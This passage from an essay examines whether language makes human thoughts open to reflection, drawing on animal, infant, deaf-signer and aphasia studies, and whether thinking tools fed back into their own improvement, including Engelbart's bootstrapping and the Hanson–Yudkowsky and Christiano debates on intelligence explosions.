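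As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* explains Carruthers's account, the brain first represents how some words sound. The system that understands other people's speech then interprets the words, and the brain combines sound and meaning into one conscious event. The person hears words that already mean something, so she doesn't notice any interpretation. This is why Bermúdez can cite Carruthers to support his own view that meaning is settled before a person becomes aware of the words.

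The two nevertheless disagree about what an inner sentence does. Bermúdez thinks it lets people hold the thought itself in mind, while Carruthers thinks it is a cue to what they think, which they can misread. A man passed over for promotion might say to himself "I don't really mind" and take this as a report of how he feels, when he is only trying to cheer himself up.

In *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, Jorba raises a difficulty for theories on which people infer their thoughts from inner speech. People who think without words still seem to know what they are thinking. Carruthers can answer that they use other cues, such as images or the situation they are in. This answer is easier to accept for a wish to go home than for an abstract thought that comes with no image or feeling.

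### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment in 2005 that shows how convincing a mistaken self-interpretation can be. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

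People missed most of the switches and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. These explanations were about as confident and detailed as their explanations of their real choices.

Someone who picked a woman without earrings can't have picked her for her earrings. He must have looked at the photograph he was holding and worked out why a person might like it, as he could have done for a stranger's choice. Carruthers's theory predicts this. The participants' confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. But the experiment doesn't show that people's explanations are always wrong, since the experimenters had tricked the participants about what they chose, and people may have no reasons they could put into words for a quick preference between two faces. Someone who argued her way to a decision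 on paper would have a better record of her reasons to consult.

Mistakes of this kind affect some uses of verbal reflection more than others. The woman who wants to drive because "the train is always late" can check the timetable records and find that her reason is a bad one, whether or not it was her real motive. But a sincere explanation may leave out what produced the answer, as may the reasoning a language model writes out, and this matters when someone wants to correct the cause. A manager who believes he turns down applicants because of weak references might read references more carefully for years, when he is really put off by the applicants' accents. To find that out, he would have to compare his past decisions with the applications, or hide the accents and see whether his choices changed.

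## What do animals, infants and people with little language show?

If Bermúdez is right that people can think about thoughts only through sentences, animals, infants and adults who never learned a language should be unable to do it. This is hard to check because psychologists usually learn what people think about their own thinking by asking them, but with animals and infants they have to rely on behaviour.

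### Declining a hard test

Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* describes the first experiment of this kind, which J. David Smith and colleagues published in 1995. They tested a single bottlenose dolphin, which heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones came closer to 2,100. Smith's team then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with a very easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after tones far below 2,100 hertz, but pressed it more often as the tones got closer.

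The dolphin behaved like the exam candidate who skips the question about the treaty, but it may not have been monitoring its own mind. Hampton lists three other explanations. The dolphin heard the same tones many times, so it could have learned that tones in a certain range rarely earned a reward. It also wavered on hard trials, so it could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it wavered. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because all three were available at once and neither of the others attracted it strongly.

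Smith's group dealt with the first explanation in 1998. Two monkeys watched four random shapes appear one after another and then had to report whether another shape had been among them. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items on a list best, and these two declined to answer more often when the shape came from the middle. The screen did not show where in the list a shape had been, so the monkeys could not have followed a rule about what they saw. But they could still have used their own slowness as a cue, and the option to decline still appeared alongside the question. One monkey, Baker, also declined most often when the shape was new, although he was good at recognising new shapes.

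In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) had two monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. Each monkey studied an image and waited through a delay. It could then take the test and earn a favourite food for a correct answer, or decline and receive a food it liked less. On a third of the trials, it had to take the test. The monkeys scored higher on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take. If they had been choosing at random, the scores would have been the same.

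Hampton then left out the image on some trials, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays. They couldn't have learned which images to avoid, because the images changed every day, and they couldn't have relied on hesitating over the test, because they chose before seeing it. The monkeys' own memory is therefore the most likely guide to their choice, though Hampton concludes this only tentatively. He thinks a monkey might be trying to recall the image, or might detect only that it has a memory, without knowing what the memory is of.

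*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews later experiments that strengthen the case that something inside the animal guides these choices. One team disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. The pulses changed nothing the monkey could see, yet it still declined at the right times. Other monkeys bet tokens on their answers before learning whether they were right, and bet more when they were.

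Monkeys can also be confident for bad reasons. In one memory task, the contrast of the images changed the monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. In other experiments, researchers temporarily shut down parts of the frontal cortex, and the monkeys became worse at judging their memories but no worse at remembering. So confidence seems to come from a process separate from memory, which can go wrong by itself. This fits Proust's account of the source of these feelings.

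These experiments can't show whether the monkey knows that it is unsure. The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey that declines a test because it feels uneasy may be reacting to the unease as it would to thirst, without thinking that it has forgotten something. Carruthers has argued that anxiety, or a simple estimate of the risk, would be enough to produce the behaviour. In this report's terms, the monkeys show metacognition, but nobody has shown that they represent a thought as a thought.

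Capuchins, unlike macaques, rarely used an option to decline a trial, even when wrong answers brought penalties. They also often looked into see-through tubes for food they could already see. Some researchers take this difference as a sign that the macaques weren't just learning which responses brought rewards, since capuchins could have learned that too. That inference is shaky because capuchins also tolerate more risk than macaques, which gives them less reason to decline.

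### Chimpanzees that reconsider

Apes also look for information they lack. In a test by Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter, an experimenter hid food in one of several tubes, sometimes while the apes watched and sometimes behind a screen. The apes could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, and they did so more often when they had not seen the food go in. Subias and colleagues report that when looking took more effort, apes cut back mainly on unnecessary looks. When the food was especially good, they checked more often even if they had seen where it was.

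An animal might do all this because not knowing where the food is makes it curious. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues looked for something closer to doubt about a belief. They showed chimpanzees, three-year-olds and five-year-olds two boxes, each with a reward inside, and let them choose the one with the larger reward. Then they turned the boxes so that a second window, with a lens, made the other reward look larger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds often looked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, the conflict came from a partner who pointed to the other box. Children of both ages checked again, but the chimpanzees ignored the partner.

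*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim about animals, that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". The researchers gave chimpanzees a clue about which box held food and then a conflicting clue about another box. The chimpanzees switched when the second clue was stronger and mostly kept their first choice when it was weaker.

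Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes the study's best evidence that chimpanzees revise their beliefs, a test in which the first clue turns out to be worthless. A chimpanzee heard something bouncing around in one box and took it to be an apple. The experimenter then pulled a stone out of that box, and the chimpanzee switched to the other one. In another version, the experimenter sometimes pulled out a leaf as a control. Chimpanzees were less likely to switch when they saw the leaf, which could not have made the noise, so they were not simply put off by seeing something inedible come out of the box.

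Hannah Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness to reasons means "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that changing one's mind when the reason fails is evidence of this. But the chimpanzee could choose the right box by reasoning only that a stone made the noise, so that box may not hold an apple and the other is more likely to have one. It doesn't have to think about its own belief in the way the woman did when she realised that she believed the museum shut at six only because of an old sign. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* is still the closest any animal experiment has come to showing the kind of reflection Bermúdez denies to creatures without language. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* argues that apes do monitor their own beliefs, but notes the rival view that they monitor only feelings such as uncertainty and effort.

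### Infants who ask for help

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) adapted the monkey tests for 80 infants aged 20 months. Each infant watched an experimenter hide a toy under one of two boxes, waited 3 to 12 seconds, and pointed to the box they wanted. On some trials a curtain blocked the view, so the infant could only guess. The researchers showed half the infants beforehand that they could ask a parent for help. The other half were not shown this, and their parents did not respond to them.

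When they pointed, infants who could ask for help chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for those who could not. As a share of all trials, they gave about as many correct answers as the other group and fewer wrong ones, so they had been asking for help on trials they would otherwise have got wrong. If the improvement had come from having more fun with a parent involved, they should have given more correct answers. They also asked more often after longer delays and when the curtain had blocked their view.

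Goupil and colleagues argue that the infants didn't learn by trial and error which trials to avoid. Each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and the infants didn't ask for help more as the session went on. They also didn't simply turn to a parent when no answer came to mind. Infants in the other group sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones.

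Of the 40 infants who could ask for help, 14 never did, and they scored 56 per cent, the same as the group without help. These 14 tended to have smaller vocabularies, but with so few infants this could be chance, or they may have understood the game less well. Infants of 20 months already know some words, but children begin to talk about mental states only in their third year, so the experiment tests minds that have some language but no words for knowing and thinking.

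Goupil and colleagues call this explicit metacognition, because the infants communicated their uncertainty. But a child who feels stuck and has learned that a parent can help would do the same thing, without needing to think of herself as ignorant. The experiment adds to the monkey results by showing that, after very little training, the feeling can guide communication as well as choice.

Slightly older children can say whether they know something, but they do it badly. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied what three- and four-year-olds knew about the contents of a box and let them inform another person. The children generally took account of their own ignorance when deciding whether to do so, but when asked directly whether they knew, they tended to claim knowledge they didn't have. If their access to their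 own uncertainty came from language, one would expect their spoken answers to be more accurate than their decisions.

### Growing up without a language

Most of the evidence about people with little language concerns their understanding of other people's minds. The standard measure is the false-belief test, in which Sally puts a biscuit in a drawer and leaves, someone moves it to a desk, and the child has to predict where Sally will look. To answer "in the drawer" by reasoning about Sally's belief, the child has to understand that a person can believe something untrue. Questioning one's own beliefs requires the same understanding, but a person could have it and never apply it to herself. How far the results apply to thinking about one's own thoughts therefore depends on whether Carruthers is right that people use the same faculty to interpret themselves and others.

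Jill and Peter de Villiers, whose proposal Clark drew on, think that children get the idea from the grammar of sentences such as "Sally thinks the biscuit is in the drawer". According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, their 2003 study found that deaf children who learned to speak late also passed false-belief tests late, despite normal intelligence and active social lives. They were just as late on tests that needed no words, so the delay was not only due to trouble with the questions. The best predictor of success was how well a child produced sentences with verbs of saying or thinking.

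Grammar does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared deaf children who had signed from birth with deaf children of hearing parents, who usually start later. Their two studies, of 100 and 39 children, used pictures of characters' thoughts to keep talking to a minimum. The late signers did worse even after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and self-control. A child who starts late misses years of conversation as well as grammar, and in conversation people often mention what they want, think or have forgotten.

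Researchers can try to separate the effects of language from those of age by studying deaf signers in Nicaragua. Deaf children who came together at a centre in Managua in the late 1970s and early 1980s created a new sign language, and children who entered later developed it further. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested adults and adolescents who used the language. In one task, described in Scientific American, two boys in a story store a toy under a bed, one boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer completes the story by choosing either a picture in which the boy who left looks under the bed or one in which he looks in the toy's new location.

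Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed to show an understanding of false belief. People who had learned the richer form were more likely to choose the correct picture. The adults with the early form had far more experience of other people than a child who passes such tests, so experience alone had not been enough. Over the two years of the study, signers whose language developed also improved at the task. This improvement is better evidence that language helps people understand false belief than a single comparison between groups, but the signers also had two more years of conversation, which may have taught them about beliefs in other ways.

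*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a shared language. Such people are called homesigners because they communicate with their families through gestures they invented. The four had jobs and friends and showed no signs of social impairment. The researchers compared them with six signers from the first Managua group and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

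Their test used hardly any words. A participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate with four, and found that those four were ceramic fakes. Then someone who had not seen this came in, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would call the best. In a second task, participants found that a matchbox held a key and predicted whether a newcomer would match it with a candle or a padlock.

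| Group | Passed the biscuit task | Passed the matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-group signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would act on what the homesigners knew to be true, and would pick the two real biscuits or match the matchbox with the padlock, so they weren't guessing. They did as well as everyone else on other tasks, such as working out what another person saw from across a table and remembering what a photograph showed after the scene in it had changed. So their difficulty was with false beliefs in particular, since they could handle a picture that no longer matched the world.

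Four people is a very small group, and the Spanish speakers' results make it harder to conclude that a lack of language explains the failures. They had a full language from birth, yet half of them failed the easier task. Perhaps schooling also matters, or the task confuses people who aren't used to tests. Gagne and Coppola also mention that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so homesigners may assume that a hearing newcomer already knows about the fakes. Five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier and did no better this time, which suggests that they needed more than practice with people.

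After discovering the fake biscuits, all four homesigners changed their choice to the plate with two real ones. Gagne and Coppola take this to mean that they understood that their own earlier belief had been false. That seems too generous, because to change plates they only needed to learn that the biscuits were fake. To find out whether they could think about their own mistake, the experimenters would have had to ask what they had believed at first, which is difficult without a shared language.

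### Losing language in adulthood

However, results from people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, seem to show that people can reason about others' beliefs with little grammar. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe damage to the left half of his brain who had lost most of his grammar but could still pass tests of this reasoning. They and Stephen Want reported a second such patient the next year.

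These patients might have kept the particular grammar that the de Villiers think matters, in which one clause sits inside another. In *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly and colleagues tested a third patient, PH, who had trouble with such sentences. He still performed almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tests. He also passed a nonverbal second-order test, which requires working out what one person believes about another person's belief.

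The evidence from these patients is compatible with the Nicaraguan findings. PH shows that an adult can reason about beliefs without intact grammar, but he had decades of ordinary conversation before his injury. The homesigners suggest that people may need language to acquire this ability in the first place. Similarly, someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus may later add in her head, but that would not show that she could have learned without the abacus.

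The de Villiers' hypothesis is about acquisition, so PH's case doesn't contradict it. The case is harder for Bermúdez to explain, because he thinks a person needs a sentence each time she consciously thinks about a thought. He could say that PH kept many words, or that PH predicted what people would do from simpler cues, such as what they had seen. The first answer doesn't help much if, as Bermúdez claims, thinking about a thought requires sentence structure, not only words. The second is harder to believe when the test is about beliefs about beliefs. His best answer may be that PH solved the tests without consciously examining any belief, which the tests can't rule out.

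Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that what such patients can still do after losing language supports Fodor's inner code, Mentalese. Their abilities do support the weaker claim that people can think in some form other than a language like English or Spanish. But that form could be less like a language than Mentalese is, and because these patients grew up speaking, their abilities can't show that it was there before they learned to speak.

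### Scans and silent minds

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combine the aphasia cases with brain scans in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). Researchers can locate a person's language areas by finding the parts of the brain that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, then measure the activity of those areas during other tasks. The areas respond strongly to speech, writing and signing, but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles or wordless films that make viewers think about characters' minds. Fedorenko and her co-authors conclude that language passes on knowledge and reflects the sophistication of human thought but did not create that sophistication.

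This conflicts with the earlier scans in which exact sums activated speech-related areas, possibly because the older studies averaged many brains together. Language areas lie next to areas that become active in almost any hard task, and their position varies from person to person, so an average can blur the two. Locating the areas in each person separately avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the newer results.

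The scans don't rule out a role for language in reflection. Almost all of them are of adults who learned language on time, so, like the aphasia cases, they show little about how people acquire an ability. The tasks also seldom require anyone to judge one of their own beliefs. And if someone puts a thought into words for a second or two at a difficult step, as Clark's chess player does when she reaches for her queen, it might barely show up in a scan that averages activity over a whole task. The scans are evidence against the idea that people reason in English from start to finish, but Clark doesn't hold that view.

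People who report little or no inner speech provide another test. Nedergaard and Lupyan tested 46 of them, and 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech, on rhymes, memory for words and switching between tasks. The first group did no worse at switching, although psychologists had thought that people did this partly by silently telling themselves what to do next. This is some evidence that self-instruction matters less than Clark thinks, though people may remind themselves in other ways.

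The comparison did not test whether the two groups differ in how well they examine their own beliefs. It also sorted people by questionnaire. Hurlburt, who interviews people about what was in their minds at random moments, has found that they are often wrong about how much they talk to themselves. A better study would sort people by such interviews, give them arguments to judge or past decisions to explain, and see whether those with little inner speech did worse when they could neither speak nor write.

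### Learning what a feeling of doubt means

In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues Dan Bang, Nicholas Shea, Chris Frith and Stephen Fleming suggest that people learn explicit metacognition from each other. They accept that animals monitor their uncertainty and that humans inherit this ability. But they think people may learn which inner signals are worth attending to, what those signals mean, and how to express them.

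A father might watch his daughter hesitate over a puzzle piece and say, "You're not sure where that goes, are you?" He can see only the hesitation, but she also feels unsure. After many such remarks, she can connect the feeling with the words. Later she can say that she isn't sure, or notice that she felt the same way before her last mistake.

This would explain why the three- and four-year-olds in Kim and colleagues' study acted on their ignorance before they could report it. It also fits the infants in Goupil and colleagues' study, who looked to their parents selectively on hard trials only if someone had first shown them that asking would work. It would also explain why a full language was not enough for some of the unschooled Spanish speakers, who may have had less practice with the kind of question on the test.

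Explicit metacognition might simply mature with age, however people talk to the child, rather than depend on language. Finding that talkative parents have more self-aware children wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations, because parents pass on genes as well as habits of speech. Researchers could test them better by randomly assigning some parents to talk about uncertainty with their children, then measuring whether those children became better at telling what they know from what they don't.

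Even if Heyes and her colleagues are right, not all of the teaching has to be done through language. The infants in the experiment on asking for help learned what to do from a demonstration. But it is hard to see how anyone could use gestures alone to teach the difference between forgetting something and never having known it, or between a guess and a well-supported belief.

### How much reflection is possible without language?

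There is strong evidence that creatures without language can sense their own uncertainty and act on it. Macaques decline tests they would probably fail, apes look before they choose, and infants with no words for knowing ask for help. The simplest learned-cue explanations don't fit the results of the best experiments. Sensing one's own uncertainty in this way is metacognition in Proust's sense, and Bermúdez's argument doesn't rule it out.

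Chimpanzees reconsider a choice when the grounds for it no longer hold, so this too can probably happen without language. We don't yet know whether they think about their reasons or only about what made the noise in the box.

Language very likely helps people learn that beliefs can be false. The findings on the deaf children and the Nicaraguan signers support this, although nobody has separated grammar, vocabulary, conversation and schooling well enough to say how much each contributes. People who have learned this can still apply it to others after their own grammar is badly damaged. It would be surprising if they could no longer apply it to themselves, but the tests that PH and the earlier patients took did not cover this.

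Nobody has clearly shown that a person or animal without language can judge that one of its own beliefs is badly supported, explain why it made a choice, or set out to correct a habit of thought. Clark's argument is about these forms of reflection. The lack of evidence is a weak reason to think they are impossible without language, because the easiest way to detect them is to ask the subject. The first step of the linking argument, that language made human thoughts open to inspection, is therefore plausible for this demanding kind of reflection but false for the simpler kind that people share with monkeys.

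## Did language let humans improve their own thinking?

Someone who can judge her own beliefs can also try to improve how she forms them. The next two steps of the linking argument are that people did this, and that each improvement helped people make more. We can check whether human history fits these steps by looking at the tools people built for thinking.

### Tools that helped to make other tools

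Writing seems to have begun as bookkeeping. Farmers in ancient Sumer paid tribute to priests in grain and other produce, and tracking these payments led to written signs and numerals. Although nobody was trying to improve human thought, writing let a reader compare a claim with one written a year earlier, which a listener can't easily do with a speech. Writing also led to a new way of training people, as Sumerians set up schools to teach reading, writing and arithmetic.

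Writing probably helped people develop logic too. Aristotle studied arguments by replacing their terms with letters. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. Someone who has checked this pattern once doesn't have to check every argument that follows it.

Arithmetic improved when people adopted numerals in which a digit's position shows its value. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil works out 47 times 6, which is 282, and 47 times 30, which is 1,410, and adds them to get 1,692. The same steps work for any two numbers, and she only has to memorise the times tables up to nine. Faster calculation helped astronomers. Johannes Kepler prepared his tables of planetary positions using the newly invented logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Later, George Boole turned logic into a kind of algebra, and in 1937 Claude Shannon showed that electrical switches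 could carry it out. Engineers used that principle to build computers, and they now use computers to design new ones.

The scientific method is the clearest case of people deliberately correcting their own thinking. A doctor who believes in a drug tends to see improvement in the patients who take it. Once researchers recognised this bias, they could design trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug. Doctors still have the bias, but the trial stops it from affecting the result.

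So thinking tools did help people make more thinking tools. Iron and railways also helped people make more iron and railways, and some writers on AI call this pattern weak recursion. It is harder to show that the improvement was recursive in Sunehag's sense, which requires each advance to take less work than a comparable one before it. Nobody knows how much work it took to invent logic, or how to compare that with inventing calculus. A tool can also speed up one job without making its own replacement easier to find, as logarithms did for astronomy.

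### Four stages of cognition

In *The Evolution of Cognition*, first published in 1990, the linguist David Hays and his collaborator William Benzon argue that new processes of thought appear as culture evolves (Hays and Benzon, 2006). They divide this history into four "ranks", each with its own way of handling abstract ideas and a medium that makes doing so routine. The dates below come from Benzon's (2014) guide to the theory.

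| Rank | Medium | Way of handling abstract ideas | Rough start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Metaphor | 50,000 years ago |
| 2 | Writing | Defining words with other words | 5,000 years ago |
| 3 | Calculation | Algorithms | 500 years ago |
| 4 | Computing | Control | 50 years ago |

A speaker uses a metaphor to describe something abstract in terms of something familiar, as in "time is running out." She can use a definition to explain "debt" as what a borrower still owes. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps, such as long multiplication. "Control" is the least obvious of the four. People had used algorithms for centuries before Alan Turing explained what an algorithm is by describing a machine that performs one action at one moment and another at the next. He then described a single machine that could carry out any algorithm, which required him to reason about algorithms themselves.

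In Benzon's account, each rank operates on the thought processes of the ranks before it. This is like Clark's account of putting a thought into words, except that people learn to examine a whole way of thinking, and this takes centuries.

The dates suggest that each rank arrived ten times faster than the one before. Benzon points out that, at this rate, another should have arrived about five years ago, and he doubts the pattern can continue. People have to invent each new system, and getting beyond the one they grew up with takes time and effort. This limit applies to human learners, so machines might not share it.

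However, we shouldn't read much into four rounded dates. Elsewhere in the guide, Benzon puts the start of the second rank between 5,000 and 10,000 years ago. People also know more about recent inventions, so any list of milestones is likely to cluster near the present.

Benzon acknowledges that the theory also doesn't explain why people moved from one rank to the next. Perhaps writing led to better arithmetic, or perhaps trade and larger cities created a need for both. In *Lecture Three*, Benzon (2023) suggests also considering the social mechanisms that support the cognitive ones, which the original paper doesn't discuss. Without schools, for example, few people would have learned long multiplication.

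### Engelbart's plan to speed up the loop

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to run this kind of loop on purpose. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that the thing to improve was a whole system, made up of a person and four kinds of help:

- artefacts, the physical objects people use to handle materials or symbols;
- language, the concepts people divide the world into and the symbols they attach to them;
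- methodology, the procedures and strategies people use to solve problems;
- training, the practice they need before they can use the other three well.

He thought people can only take small mental steps, and that these aids let them solve a large problem by breaking it into small steps. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness. He also expected that improving one part of the system would lead to improvements in the others.

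Engelbart described earlier progress in similar terms. Counting lets a shepherd check whether any of his 27 sheep are missing by remembering one number instead of what each sheep looks like. Later, people learned to move symbols around on paper. Engelbart expected computers to be the next stage, because they could store, rearrange and display symbols very quickly.

Douglas Engelbart suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols affect both their language and how they think. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing became slower and less precise, and it grew larger when he hurried. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records, done fewer calculations and developed different ideas. The demonstration shows that a bad tool makes writing harder, but the effect on a civilisation's ideas is speculation.

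Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He wanted to start with computer programmers. Their work was fairly easy to judge, since one can check whether a program works. His research also required a lot of programming, so better tools for programmers would speed up the search for better tools. He called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan.

He also wanted to improve how the team improved. In a fictional demonstration, he imagined a computer that reviewed the record of how people had built an argument and picked out the steps that had contributed most. The team then used this to plan its later work, improving its method of improvement as well as its skill.

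Engelbart came to call his strategy bootstrapping. In 1968, his team demonstrated a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Thirty years later he was still promoting bootstrapping, in a talk published as *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999).

### Why didn't it take off?

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in a blog debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book. Hanson had asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools until it could more or less take over the world. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew. Engelbart had understood early how computer tools could improve each other, and he had led a skilled team for years. Engelbart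 never claimed that his team would overtake everyone else, but Hanson asked what odds of that would have been reasonable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive", partly because its tools couldn't help with most of the work of thinking. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because the software doesn't help the writer come up with a good argument. Yudkowsky thought such tools would also help little with inventing better software, so each gain would lead to a much smaller one and the process would soon stop.

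The other problem was that Engelbart's team did only a small part of the work its progress depended on. If a group creates 1 per cent of the technology it uses, making the group 50 per cent more productive speeds up the whole process by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky thought this would be different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the work done outside the team.

Hanson was more doubtful that any single project could do this. He argued throughout the debate that progress comes from many small innovations across the economy, and that people who imagine a small group getting far ahead forget how much that group depends on everyone else. An AI company buys its chips, electricity and most of its software from others, so in his view it would have Engelbart's second problem too.

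Engelbart's case can't settle this disagreement, because his team both had unchanged human brains and depended on the rest of the world. Yudkowsky made up his percentages to illustrate his point, so they don't show which problem mattered more either.

It isn't clear that anyone carried out Engelbart's full plan. According to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*, when someone asked him in 2010 how much of it people had implemented, he half-jokingly answered 3.6 per cent. Millions of people use a mouse, but few have had the kind of training he had in mind or designed new languages and methods to go with their computers.

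A reader of the debate objected that Engelbart's loop had taken off, since nobody could design a modern processor without the previous generation of processors. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity as a whole was improving very quickly compared with other animals. But he wanted to know whether one project could improve very quickly compared with the rest of humanity, and Engelbart's had not.

### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

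Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about how to interpret an earlier and much larger jump in ability. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans have built cities and sent people to the moon. If a modest change to the brain made that difference, a modest change to the design of an AI system might make a similar one.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the improvement in human thinking to better brains. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he examines why the brains of human ancestors kept growing. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, so natural selection should favour a larger one only if its benefits outweigh these disadvantages. He infers that the benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. He warns against using this growth to calculate directly how much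 intelligence a larger brain adds. If he is right about the wiring, better algorithms could similarly make an AI system more capable on the same hardware.

Hanson gives more credit to culture. Animals rely mostly on genes to pass on what their species has learned, but humans can copy an invention within days and pass it on to unrelated people. He describes human history as a series of eras in which this sharing became more effective. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years during the foraging era, every thousand years or so after farming began, and about every fifteen years after industry spread. AI might start another such era, but Hanson would expect many firms to share in it, as many farms and factories shared in earlier ones.

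On this view, people get much of what looks like their own intelligence from earlier generations. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly locates much of human intelligence in civilisation as a whole. A clever child growing up in isolation wouldn't invent arithmetic, let alone physics, but children can learn both at school because other people worked them out and wrote them down.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, has another explanation for the jump. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he pointed out that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology. Simple changes may therefore have been available that would have made them much better at both, but selection didn't particularly favor those changes early on. Similarly, if a farmer has bred cattle only for milk, one small change might make them much better at pulling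 a plough.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems at every stage. Christiano therefore expects them to find the easy improvements as they go, and to build a slightly worse version of any very powerful system first. He still thinks progress could become extremely fast. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether it would come as a sudden jump from systems that have little effect on the world.

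If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, language models have already received much of what chimpanzees lack. They learn from textbooks, arguments and computer programs that people took centuries to produce. The human jump is then a poor reason to expect a similar one from today's models, because they already have access to human culture. They might still develop a faster culture of their own, in which one system's discovery reaches all the others almost at once. Developers would need to store the discoveries and train models on them or make them available in some other way.

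Brains and culture may not be competing explanations. Henrich argues that genes and culture have driven human evolution together for over a million years. Once people have useful skills to teach, a child with a brain better suited to learning them has an advantage. Her descendants can then learn and pass on still more. This feedback could also explain why the return on extra brain tissue was rising, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that improved wiring came first.

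### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer found evidence of a feedback loop that doesn't require brains to improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) summarises his 1993 study of population and economic growth over the past million years. Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, better ideas let the land support more people, and those people have further ideas.

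If *P* is the population and *k* is a constant, the pattern is

d*P*/d*t* = *kP*².

Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250. An endless series of doublings would fit into 2,000 years. Real populations can't become infinite, so the pattern has to break down eventually. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children.

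The data for most of the million years are weak. Nobody counted prehistoric populations, so researchers estimate them from assumptions such as how many foragers an area of land could feed. Errors in these estimates carry over to the growth rates calculated from them. The estimates are also far apart in time, so any booms and collapses in between don't show up. The figures might fit Hanson's separate eras just as well as Kremer's smooth acceleration. If so, something else, such as a warmer climate that made farming possible, might explain why one era gave way to the next.

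Another of Kremer's tests relied less on ancient population figures. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and the densest population, while the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. Kremer would expect this pattern if larger populations produce more ideas. But the test compares only five places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

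Even if Kremer is right, his result doesn't show that people became better at improving their thinking. A million people would probably invent more than a thousand people would, even if they all thought as their grandparents did. Ord describes the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that new ideas became harder to find, but technology kept growing exponentially because it supported an exponentially growing population. That would fit the falling research productivity that Sunehag mentions.

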